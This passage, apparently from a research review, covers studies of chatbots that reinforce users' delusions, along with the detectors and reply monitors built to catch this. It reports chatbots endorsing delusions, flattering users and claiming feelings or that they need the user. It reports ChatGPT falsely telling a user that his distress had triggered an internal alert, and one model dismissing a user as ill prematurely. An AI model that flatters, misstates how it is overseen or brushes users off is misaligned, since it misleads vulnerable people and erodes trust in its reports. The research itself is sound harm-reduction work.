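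People who post about paranoia may differ in other ways, such as how often or how emotionally they write. The researchers therefore used each person's number of posts, vocabulary and subjects to estimate how likely they were to belong to the first group, and compared people with similar estimates. This reduced the average difference between the groups on these measures from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations and left 18,596 people in the comparison group.

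GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, imitated each person based on five of their old posts and an instruction to reply in the same style. It then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with a small version of Llama or Qwen, two models that anyone can download. A separate program scored the messages from 0 to 1. Because the program was trained on Reddit posts, the score estimates how likely a message is to have come from one of the delusion-related forums.

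| Chatbot | Delusion-related group: average score | Change per turn | Comparison group: average score | Change per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 |

The two groups' scores moved in opposite directions with all three chatbots, and did so again in conversations of 20 and 50 turns. Scores rose fastest, by 0.013 to 0.019 per turn, when the conversation was about whether reality is fake or simulated. They also rose with every chatbot in conversations about compulsive thinking, being watched or targeted, and being special or destined for something. In the conversations about reality, the chatbots wrote things like "it can be difficult to fully prove what is real". That is true, but someone like Eugene Torres, who suspected that he was living in a simulation, could easily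 take it as agreement.

The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. With each chatbot, the overall rise per turn is larger than the rise within any single theme. Unless the researchers calculated the two figures differently, the conversations must also have drifted from lower-scoring themes to higher-scoring ones, so part of the rise would come from a change of subject. With Qwen, the score for astrology rose as fast as the score for doubts about reality, although belief in astrology is not a delusion. Many people in the first group may not have had delusions either. Some of the forums were about depersonalisation, a feeling of being unreal that people usually recognise as only a feeling.

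### Replies adjusted to the user's score

Shimgekar and colleagues then repeated the conversations, this time adding the score of the user's latest message to the chatbot's instructions before each reply. The delusion-related group's scores now fell, by 0.019 per turn with GPT-5 and Llama and by 0.017 with Qwen. Two people who read 100 of the conversations could usually tell which ones had used the scores, because the delusional language decreased in those.

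This is the study's best evidence that the chatbot's replies matter. When the same simulated users received the adjusted replies, their scores fell instead of rising. Without this result, the rise in the first experiment could be explained entirely by GPT-5-nano repeatedly returning to the five posts it had to imitate.

However, a score can fall without the belief weakening. If a chatbot stops discussing surveillance and asks how the user slept, a cooperative simulated user will write about sleep, and the score will drop. A real person might answer the question and still believe that the neighbours are listening.

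### Why a simulated user can't show a change in belief

A person's delusion continues after they close the laptop, and they may miss work or lie awake because of it. A simulated user is only a series of messages, with no conviction, preoccupation or distress behind them. Even a real person's words can be misleading. The Danish student left hospital while still psychotic because he knew what to say.

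It is also hard to know whether simulated users are easier or harder to influence than real people. They run on language models, which tend to follow the tone of a conversation and give way under pressure, so they may accept a chatbot's suggestions more readily than a person would. But researchers often tell them to stay in character, which may make them keep expressing a belief that a real person would have dropped.

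Researchers also can't use simulations to find out who is vulnerable, because they decide that in advance. If they instruct a model to play a lonely person who grows more deluded, the result isn't evidence of whether real lonely people do. The simulation can still show how a chatbot replies to a message that sounds lonely. Shimgekar and colleagues accordingly describe their conversations as stress tests and make no clinical claims.

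### Free and paid ChatGPT

The simplest test of a chatbot is to send it one message and grade the reply. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT this way, including the free one that anyone could use without an account. The researchers wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis, based on an interview that clinicians use to find people at risk, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and wording. They sent every message once to each version in August 2025. Clinicians then rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing how it had been produced.

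| Version | Odds of a worse rating for psychotic messages, compared with ordinary ones | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (paid default) | 9 times as high | 4 to 21 |
| GPT-4o (older paid version) | 14 times as high | 6 to 37 |
| Free version | 43 times as high | 18 to 113 |

The study's main analysis, which combined all three versions, found an odds ratio of 26 for the free version. News reports described this as "26 times more likely", which is wrong because odds are not probabilities. If 10% of replies to ordinary messages got a worse rating, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 26 gives odds of 26 to 9, or a probability of about 74%. A worse rating would then be about seven times as likely, which is still a very large difference.

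GPT-5 did better than the free version, but the test was too small to show whether it did better than GPT-4o. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that GPT-5 and GPT-4o were statistically no different, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer.

Most people use the free version. The JAMA Network press release *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* adds that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor. If so, some of the people who most need careful replies are the least able to pay for them. This would put them at higher risk even if they were no more easily influenced than anyone else.

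Both products have changed since then. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, March 2026) reported that OpenAI had released at least two new versions after the test. The gap between the free and paid versions may therefore no longer be the size it was in 2025, but a gap can reappear whenever a company keeps its better models for paying customers.

### Hints and grand ideas

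A user who states a delusion openly may get a better reply than one who only hints at it. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, September 2025) introduced Psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion grows over 12 turns and leads to a harmful plan. The user states the delusion and the plan outright in half of the scripts, and disguises them as reasonable requests in the other half. In an invented example, one user might say that God wants him to give away his savings, while another asks how to empty a savings account today.

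A language model scored eight chatbots' replies from 0 (challenged the delusion) to 2 (agreed with it or added to it). The average score was 0.91, and the chatbots did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. They suggested getting help in about a third of the turns where it would have been appropriate, and in 51 of 128 conversations they never suggested it.

Grandiose and messianic beliefs got the most agreement, averaging 1.13, compared with 0.74 for romantic delusions and 0.66 for delusions of reference, in which ordinary events seem to carry personal messages. Shen and colleagues likewise found that grandiose messages got worse replies than messages expressing other delusions. Chatbots may therefore encourage grandiose ideas more than others, which could help explain why the delusions in reported chatbot cases are so often grandiose. A claim to have made a great discovery can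 look like ordinary ambition, which chatbots are supposed to support. But Psychosis-bench had no separate category for persecutory delusions, so it can't show whether grandiose beliefs get more encouragement than persecutory ones.

### Which conditions get the worst replies

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of users. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in August 2026. The study combined five conditions (psychosis, mania, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance or permission to do something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

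Replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania, and for these users they also worsened more quickly over the conversation. They were least concerning for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the condition alone mattered less than its combination with what the user wanted. Users with psychosis got especially bad replies when they sought a close bond with the chatbot, and users with mania did when they played down their symptoms. Someone who cheerfully writes that she no longer needs sleep might therefore get a more dangerous reply than someone who asks whether she is ill.

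The ranking measures the chatbots' behaviour, so it doesn't show that people with mania are more easily influenced than people with depression. It does suggest that people with mania would get more encouragement from the same chatbot. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, says that clinicians who rated the same conversations substantially agreed with the automatic ratings. It also warns that the simulated users were designed to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often bad replies occur in ordinary use.

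### Delusions combined with distress

People with delusions may also be suicidal, and a chatbot then has to respond to the danger without accepting the delusion. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models could do this. They created 30 fictional people using details from 40 real cases, and had a language model play each person both with and without a delusion. In both versions, the person became more distressed over 16 turns and, in the last four, talked about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else.

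GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53% to 61%. The smaller models were also less likely to suggest help when there was a delusion. During the four most dangerous turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested it at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but in 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested help more often when there was a delusion.

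The weaker models failed even though they could recognise the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, they recognised moderate distress in at least 88% of the dangerous turns, with or without a delusion. But the longer a model had gone along with the user's delusion, the less likely it was to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). Going along with the user's account had no such effect when there was no delusion. Sympathising with the user's feelings reduced suggestions of help about equally in both versions, so agreement with the story seems to explain why the delusional conversations differed.

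Telling the weaker models to assess distress made their replies less harmful, but not when the user was deluded. Telling them to check for a delusion and then plan the reply did reduce their agreement with delusions, but they often got the check wrong. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages that contained no delusions.

These results concern the risk of serious harm more than the risk of becoming deluded. A suicidal person who believes that death is part of a divine plan could get less help from a weak model than an equally desperate person without that belief would, but might get more help from a strong model.

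### Long conversations

Gemini's replies to Allan Brooks suggested that a long history can make a chatbot more encouraging of delusions. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* by giving five models different amounts of the same simulated conversation, up to 116 turns, and rating 200 replies by hand. The effect differed between models. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the user's delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down.

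*DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, uses real conversations from 18 of the people who donated their chat logs. The researchers gave each model up to 20 messages of a log, ending with one from the user, and had it write the next reply. They then moved on to the user's next message in the original log, so every model faced the same conversation and no model's reply could change what the user said next.

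The models encouraged delusions much less than the chatbots in the original logs had. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the logs. Most of the logs came from GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was 50.3%. They had chosen those conversations because they contained harmful replies, so a rerun was likely to give a lower rate even if the model had not improved. The original chatbots may also have had access to memories of earlier chats. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the fall from 86.2%.

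Adding more of the earlier conversation made the chatbot's replies worse. An extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6. These increases remained after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way, so a long history seems to do more than give the model bad examples to copy. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 350 extra messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

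Long conversations therefore seem to add to a user's risk. People who talk at length are often lonely, sleepless or already preoccupied with an idea, so the users who most need a good reply may be less likely to get one because their conversations are long.

One good reply can also improve later ones. When the researchers in the *Nature Medicine* study replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation with a better one, the chatbot then behaved more safely. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that the effect lasted through the next five turns. The chat logs had already suggested that earlier replies shape later ones, but this is better evidence because the researchers changed the earlier reply themselves.

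### Noticing psychosis and advising a break

Psychosis usually develops over a much longer period than a test of ten or twenty turns covers. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages, one for each day of a month, as if from a stressed and isolated man. He begins by asking whether companies track his data. By the second week he suspects that algorithms are shaping his friends' and colleagues' opinions, and he later becomes psychotic. The researchers sent the same messages to 15 models, and four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the problem as a possible illness.

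| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days on which it advised a break from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

A chatbot can warn a user too early. On day three, the man has only said that he slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices. Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 treated this as illness and sent him away too quickly, before helping him examine the idea. A worried user who isn't psychotic might find such a reply insulting and move to a more agreeable chatbot.

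They also criticise the two GPT-5.1 models for continuing to offer themselves as helpers after recognising the illness, because the man's delusions had come to involve AI. Leaving the conversation might not have been safer for a real person, especially someone with nobody else to talk to. The man's messages were fixed in advance, so he got worse however good the replies were. Each model had only one conversation, so small differences in timing are unreliable.

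### Which models do well

The tests used different models, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking:

| Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis-bench (Au Yeung and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o, Grok, Gemini |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
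| Sterna and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| *DelusionEval* (Moore and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Aquilina and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-30B |

Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models generally do well, and both companies have since released newer ones. But a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best scores of the eight models in Psychosis-bench, yet it never identified the man in the 30-day script as ill. The Psychosis-bench users soon voice dramatic beliefs and plans, whereas his suspicions grow slowly out of reasonable questions about privacy. A model could therefore be fairly safe for a user who suddenly announces a divine mission but fail one who gradually becomes paranoid over a month.

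Newer and larger models are not always better. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o encouraged delusions more than the older GPT-4-turbo did, and letting models reason before answering made little difference. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely encouraged delusions, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

Most of these tests reached the models through a programming interface, without the stored memories or company instructions that apply in an app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that researchers almost never test the apps people use, and ran 56 conversations to compare app and interface responses. Until such comparisons are routine, a good test result is weak evidence of how ChatGPT will respond to a subscriber with a year of saved memories.

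### Flattery in experiments with volunteers

Experiments with human volunteers can show whether agreement changes what people think. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how agreeable chatbots are. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one example described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. Reddit users replied that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and said the park should have provided bins.

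Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. After one exchange with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced they had been in the right, and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted that chatbot more.

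Participants were assigned to chatbots at random, so differences in personality or illness can't explain these results. The results show that flattery can make ordinary people surer of themselves, so a chatbot's agreement can affect people who have no psychiatric illness. They also help explain why a user might keep using a chatbot that is misleading them. In Anthropic's data, too, conversations that might distort users' view of reality received more approval from users than average.

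But being too sure that you were right in an argument is very different from having a delusion. Most people overestimate how right they were in a quarrel, and often nobody can say for certain who was right. The experiments also don't show whether a participant would have stayed as certain after a friend took the other side.

### Finding out who is more easily influenced

Cheng and colleagues studied the general population, and we can't tell from an average effect who was affected. If flattery raised people's certainty by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, for example, everyone might have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 50 while the others didn't move at all. If a small group is highly susceptible, it's important to find out what its members have in common.

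To find out which people a chatbot's flattery affects most, researchers could measure loneliness, unusual experiences and trust in AI before the experiment, then check whether flattery had a larger effect on people with high scores. If half the participants are lonely, detecting a difference in flattery's effect between lonely people and others takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. A study large enough to show that flattery has an effect may therefore be far too small to show who is most affected.

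Even a clear difference between lonely participants and others would not prove that loneliness caused it, because researchers can randomly assign who gets a flattering chatbot but not who is lonely. Lonely participants may also sleep worse or be more depressed, and either could be the reason they were more easily influenced.

### Why patients can't take part in the most direct test

The most direct test would be to give some patients a chatbot that agrees with their delusions. This would be unethical because a stronger delusion can lead someone to stop taking medication, attack an imagined enemy or die by suicide. The patients would gain nothing, and some would be too ill to understand what they were agreeing to.

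Researchers who deceive participants in an experiment usually tell them the truth at the end. If the experiment has strengthened a participant's delusion, ending it and telling him the truth might not reverse the change. For example, a man who believes that scientists are secretly controlling him would learn that scientists had secretly controlled his chatbot.

Researchers can more safely test trivial beliefs. For example, they could repeat Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle and add a questionnaire about unusual experiences, to see whether people who score high on it are misled more often or are slower to change their minds when they see evidence against their guess. But participants have no personal stake in a number puzzle, so someone who easily gives up a wrong guess might still cling to the idea that a dead brother is sending messages.

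A trial with patients could also try to reduce harm rather than cause it, as the OASIS trial did by treating insomnia. Patients who already use chatbots could continue as usual or switch to one designed not to endorse delusions, with clinicians monitoring both groups. If the patients who switched became less certain of their delusions, that would be good evidence that the usual replies had helped maintain them. If nothing changed, the replies might never have mattered, or the delusions might already have been too fixed for a better chatbot to help. Patients might also secretly return to their old chatbot, so the researchers would need to know which one each person was using.

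## How an assistant could detect an escalating delusion

Some of the chatbots in the 30-day test mentioned a possible mental health problem within a week, while others never did. A chatbot has only what the user writes and what the app records, such as the time and length of each session. This information can show that a belief is growing, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis.

### Warning signs

The published cases and chat logs suggest eight signs to look for. They are not a validated test, and each has innocent explanations:

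| Warning sign | What it might look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising conviction | "I wonder if" becomes "I now know" | The user has found good evidence |
| Personal significance | News reports seem to carry messages for the user | The news really does concern their employer |
| Secrecy | The user hides the conversations from their family | The subject is private, such as an illness |
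| Dismissed counterevidence | Anyone who objects becomes part of the plot | The objections were weak |
| Lost sleep | The user has been awake for two nights and feels wonderful | A new baby or a night shift |
| Cutting people off | The user says only the chatbot understands | The user is leaving an abusive partner |
| Long night-time sessions | Five hours of messages after midnight, night after night | A deadline, or a different time zone |
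| Plans to act | The user decides to resign, stop medication or warn the authorities | An ordinary decision about work or health |

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one alone, but the absence of one sign is not very reassuring. For example, the Danish student who believed he belonged to a secret resistance movement still generally slept about eight hours a night. Plans to act on the belief are the most urgent sign, even if the belief is no firmer than the day before, because someone could be harmed.

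Users also sometimes ask whether they are losing their minds. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and the British man who had taken psilocybin asked it what mania was. A program could easily detect such questions, which come while the user is still open to an answer.

### What a conversation leaves out

A chatbot has no information about a user's diagnosis, family history or drug use unless the user mentions them. In a text chat, it also can't detect unusually fast speech or restlessness. Psychiatrists often learn that a patient's behavior has changed by asking relatives, which a chatbot can't do.

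Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Someone who writes that everything finally makes sense might have just finished a thesis or been awake for three nights. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, and others who sound completely detached from reality may be no danger to anyone.

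Users may also express a delusion indirectly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) warns that language models struggle with metaphor and subtext, so they could miss a coded reference to a persecutor. For example, a user who writes only that "the usual people" were outside again could mean smokers or people they believe are spying on them.

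### Why one message is not enough

Conversations that become delusional often show no signs of it at first. Managed Healthcare Executive describes some cases that progressed from everyday tasks to personal or philosophical questions and then to fixation. In an invented example, a man asks on Monday whether his employer can read his messages. Two weeks later he asks how to tell if a colleague is lying, and a week after that he asks how to disconnect his flat from the electricity supply. Each question is reasonable, but together they suggest that he feels increasingly threatened.

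Judging messages one at a time can cause false alarms. "I am the chosen one" could be a delusion, a joke or a line from a song, and the surrounding messages usually make clear which.

Chatbots don't reliably recognise such a sequence. In the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 treated the man's suspicions as ordinary questions for 20 days, then switched almost overnight to treating them as a possible illness. Claude Opus 3 kept switching between the two views. Four models never recognised an illness, but they gave him more emotional support and fewer factual explanations as he got worse.

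Morrin and colleagues want researchers to judge whole conversations instead of final replies. Many multi-turn tests stop after five turns, but harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues suggest recording when the first warning sign appears, how the user's certainty changes, and whether the user still considers evidence against the belief. They also suggest asking volunteers after each conversation how certain and agitated they felt and how much they wanted to continue, and then finding out how they slept.

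A live system could use the same approach, for example by scoring every message for delusion-related language, as Shimgekar and colleagues did with simulated users, and looking for a steady rise. It is reasonable to expect this to work better than judging messages one by one, but the evidence so far comes from cases and simulations. Nobody has shown that a rising score predicts which real users will become ill.

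### Monitoring the chatbot's replies

Companies could also monitor what the chatbot writes, which they control and can judge without guessing at anyone's state of mind. This matters because Mehta and colleagues found in chat logs that the chatbot's influence on its own later messages did the most to keep delusional conversations going.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, describes a system that looks for eight kinds of behaviour in a chatbot's replies. Four are claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body and to feel emotions. In the other four, the chatbot says it needs the user to stay, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

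To build the system, the researchers used prompts designed to provoke these behaviours and had language models label 47,062 replies. One person checked a sample of 644 replies and agreed with 92.4% of the labels. In the best version of the system, a lightweight statistical filter picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then judges only those.

On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the system's flags were correct (precision) and it found 76% of the behaviours present (recall), averaged across the eight behaviours. It was worst at recognising when a chatbot claimed to have emotions, perhaps because "I'm sorry to hear that" is ordinary politeness.

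Akpinar and colleagues then tried the system on real conversations. It flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies from DelusionEval, which contains conversations donated by people who had been through delusional spirals. It flagged 1.5% of about 10,000 replies sampled from WildChat, a large collection of general conversations. The 1.5% is puzzling because the two-step system is supposed to flag only replies that the language model also flags, and the model flagged only 0.4% when it was run on every WildChat reply. With either figure, the behaviours were at least about ten times as common in the DelusionEval conversations.

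The behaviours also tended to recur. After a reply in which the chatbot said it needed the user, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average one to say so again. After a reply in which it claimed to feel emotion, the next was 3.6 times as likely to do the same. Different behaviours appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would have if they were unrelated. A run of flags is therefore more informative than a single flag, which might come from an isolated "I missed you".

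But clustering doesn't show that the conversations were getting worse. Suppose half of all conversations are romances in which 20% of replies claim emotions, and the other half are about tax and contain no such claims. The average rate is 10%, but the rate just after a claim of emotion is 20%, because that conversation must be a romance. This doubling would appear even if no romance became more intense.

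The system also doesn't check for agreement with a false belief unless the chatbot promises to agree no matter what. A chatbot could tell a man for three weeks that his mathematics will save the internet without claiming to have feelings, so the system would probably have missed much of what went wrong for Brooks. Akpinar and colleagues say that their list of patterns is incomplete and that researchers still need to link these patterns to what happens to users.

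Adler (2025) analysed the million-word transcript of Brooks's conversation with Brooks's permission, and reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This shows that detection was technically possible, but it doesn't show how often the same tools would flag conversations with people who stay well. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert. Adler says this was false, so users can't rely on a chatbot's own account of how its company monitors it.

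### Delusions in audio diaries

The best test of detecting delusions in people's own words comes from outside chatbot research. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) used diaries that people across the United States with at least moderate persecutory thoughts had recorded on their phones over 30 days. The researchers took one entry from each of 136 people, used 14 entries to develop instructions for three language models, and tested the models on the other 122.

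By majority vote, the models achieved an F1 score of 0.872 for detecting delusional content in an entry and 0.779 for identifying its type. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The models did well, but a high F1 is easier to reach when delusions are common. If 70% of the entries contained delusional content, a program that flagged every entry would score 0.82.

The labels treated as correct were also uncertain. Two clinical psychologists labelled the entries, and they agreed on whether a delusion was present in only 61.8% of cases before a third expert settled their disagreements. When experienced clinicians disagree this often, a chatbot company can't expect its software to find a clear boundary.

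When given only a list of delusion types, the models assigned too many of them, and 52% to 60% of the types they assigned were correct. Adding definitions, examples and rules about what not to count raised this to between 67% and 75%. Letting two models debate the 31 entries they disagreed on made the results worse, because a model with the right answer sometimes switched to the wrong one after the other model argued for it at greater length. Language models that a company uses to check for sycophancy may therefore be sycophantic themselves.

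These results may not carry over to chatbots. Every participant already had persecutory thoughts, so the study can't show how many false alarms the models would raise among the general public, and it offers little evidence about grandiose delusions. With one entry per person, it also couldn't test whether the models would detect a belief growing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they detect

In October 2025, OpenAI said its guidelines for identifying sensitive conversations covered psychosis and mania as well as "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions". It also said ChatGPT moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, which requires detecting them as they happen.

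The company's more advanced system is narrower, covering only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now looks for warning signs that build up within a conversation or across several. OpenAI reports that safe replies in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it doesn't give the starting rates. It mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not delusions.

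Anthropic also has a live detector for suicide and self-harm. Its *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) describes a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai and can trigger a banner with helpline details. The company describes no such detector for delusions, which it tries to address by training Claude to be less sycophantic and testing the results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists mental health tests for suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but no separate one for delusions.

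Relying on the assistant to notice a problem is risky once a conversation has gone wrong. Anthropic had newer models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected only bad conversations, so some may have needed little correction. Even so, a separate program that reads the conversation may be a better detector, because it has no earlier replies to stay consistent with.

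### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because few users are in a crisis at any one time. The following illustrative calculation assumes 800 million weekly users, Raicu's figure for ChatGPT in 2025. It also assumes that exactly 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania, although this OpenAI estimate is uncertain. The imaginary detector flags 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

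| | Affected users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 560,000 | 799,440,000 |
| Flagged | 504,000 | 7,994,400 |
| Not flagged | 56,000 | 791,445,600 |

The detector flags about 8.5 million people, but only 504,000 of them (about 6%) are affected. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.06% of unaffected users, instead of 1%.

The detector's mistakes wouldn't be random, since a novelist writing about a conscious machine could set it off every evening for a year. Waiting for a second flag would therefore help less than it would if the mistakes were random. In that case, two flags in a row would catch 81% of affected users but only 0.01% of the others, and 85% of the people flagged twice would really be affected.

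Looking for several different signs would be more useful. Suppose one in ten users who mention both sleepless nights and a secret mission is affected. If the detector were as accurate in this group as in the general population, about 91% of its flags would be right. It would probably be less accurate, since the unaffected people in the group would also sound unusual, but a much larger share of its flags would still be right than among all users.

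In the first calculation, the detector wrongly flags about 16 people for every one it flags correctly. A flag can therefore justify a gentler reply, perhaps with less praise and a question about sleep, because this does little harm to the other 16, but it can't justify closing an account, calling the police or telling someone's family. Even mild measures have drawbacks. Morrin and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions can seem intrusive and drive users away. A direct statement that someone is about to hurt themselves or another person is different because it is strong evidence of danger whether or not the person is deluded.

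### Fiction and role-play

A novelist and a person with a delusion can type the same sentences. Akpinar and colleagues left requests for role-play out of their training data, and role-play then caused problems in their analysis of conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The language model working alone flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming to have a body. Of these, 77% contained actions written between asterisks, a common way to narrate a scene, compared with 25% of the other replies. Many of the flagged replies may therefore have been describing a character's body in a story.

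It would also be a mistake to ignore everything labelled as fiction. One person who donated their chat logs began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. A better sign than the label is whether the user can still discuss the story as a story, for example by complaining that the second act is too slow. It is more worrying if the hero's enemies start to share names with the user's colleagues, or if the user books a train to the place where the next chapter is set.

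### Religion and spirituality

A belief explained by a person's religion is by definition not a delusion, but a chatbot often doesn't know the user's religion. A woman who writes that God spoke to her this morning may be describing something everyone at her church would consider normal. It would be more concerning if she had recently stopped attending because God told her the congregation was against her.

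Asking whether other people share the belief is less helpful than it used to be. Nicholls and colleagues describe online "spiral" networks, with thousands of participants by some estimates, whose members treat chatbot replies about consciousness and awakening as revelations. Most of these people may be well. Morrin and colleagues note that such experiences are not recognised as mental illness but can be profoundly destabilising. Changes in sleep, work and relationships are therefore better warning signs than the strangeness of the belief.

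### Unconventional science

How someone reacts when their theory fails a test is a better sign of delusion than how implausible the theory is. Most people with a mistaken theory of physics are not delusional, and a detector that flagged implausible theories would flag every amateur who thinks Einstein was wrong, and occasionally a researcher with a good idea that few others accept yet. A person who finds an error and revises the theory is reasoning normally, while someone who decides that the error proves a cover-up may be developing a delusion.

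Even this rule would have missed Brooks, who kept asking for reality checks but was already warning government agencies. To prevent harm, a detector would have to look for people whom a chatbot is seriously misleading, whether or not they are ill.

### True reports of persecution

Some people really are being followed, and a chatbot usually can't check. One participant in the audio diary study said that people "Google me" to find things to use against them, but recognised that such thoughts were irrational. The psychologists labelled this as persecutory. One language model classified it as not a delusion because the speaker had doubts, and another gave the psychologists' answer but changed it during the debate. Employers and former partners do search for people online, so a chatbot can tell little from the words alone about whether such a belief is a delusion.

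Mistakes in either direction can be dangerous. If a chatbot treats a stalked woman's fear as a symptom, she may not go to the police. If it accepts a deluded man's account of his neighbour, he may attack the neighbour.

How a suspicion develops can help an assistant distinguish a delusion from a real threat. If a woman says that her former partner has turned up at three places she mentioned only by phone, her claim is specific and the police could investigate it. A suspicion that spreads from one colleague to strangers, newsreaders and passing aircraft looks more like a delusion. Some claims are impossible, as when a user in one of OpenAI's examples says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. But a person can be stalked and psychotic at the same time, so one impossible claim doesn't make the others false.

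### Memory and privacy

A detector that examines each chat separately can't track changes that develop across chats. The man in the 30-day test sent one message a day, and if each had been in a new chat, such a detector could not have picked up his growing suspicions. Memory across chats would also help a detector tell a recent change from a long-standing interest. Someone who has discussed telepathy cheerfully for two years is less worrying than someone who first mentioned it a few days ago and has hardly slept since.

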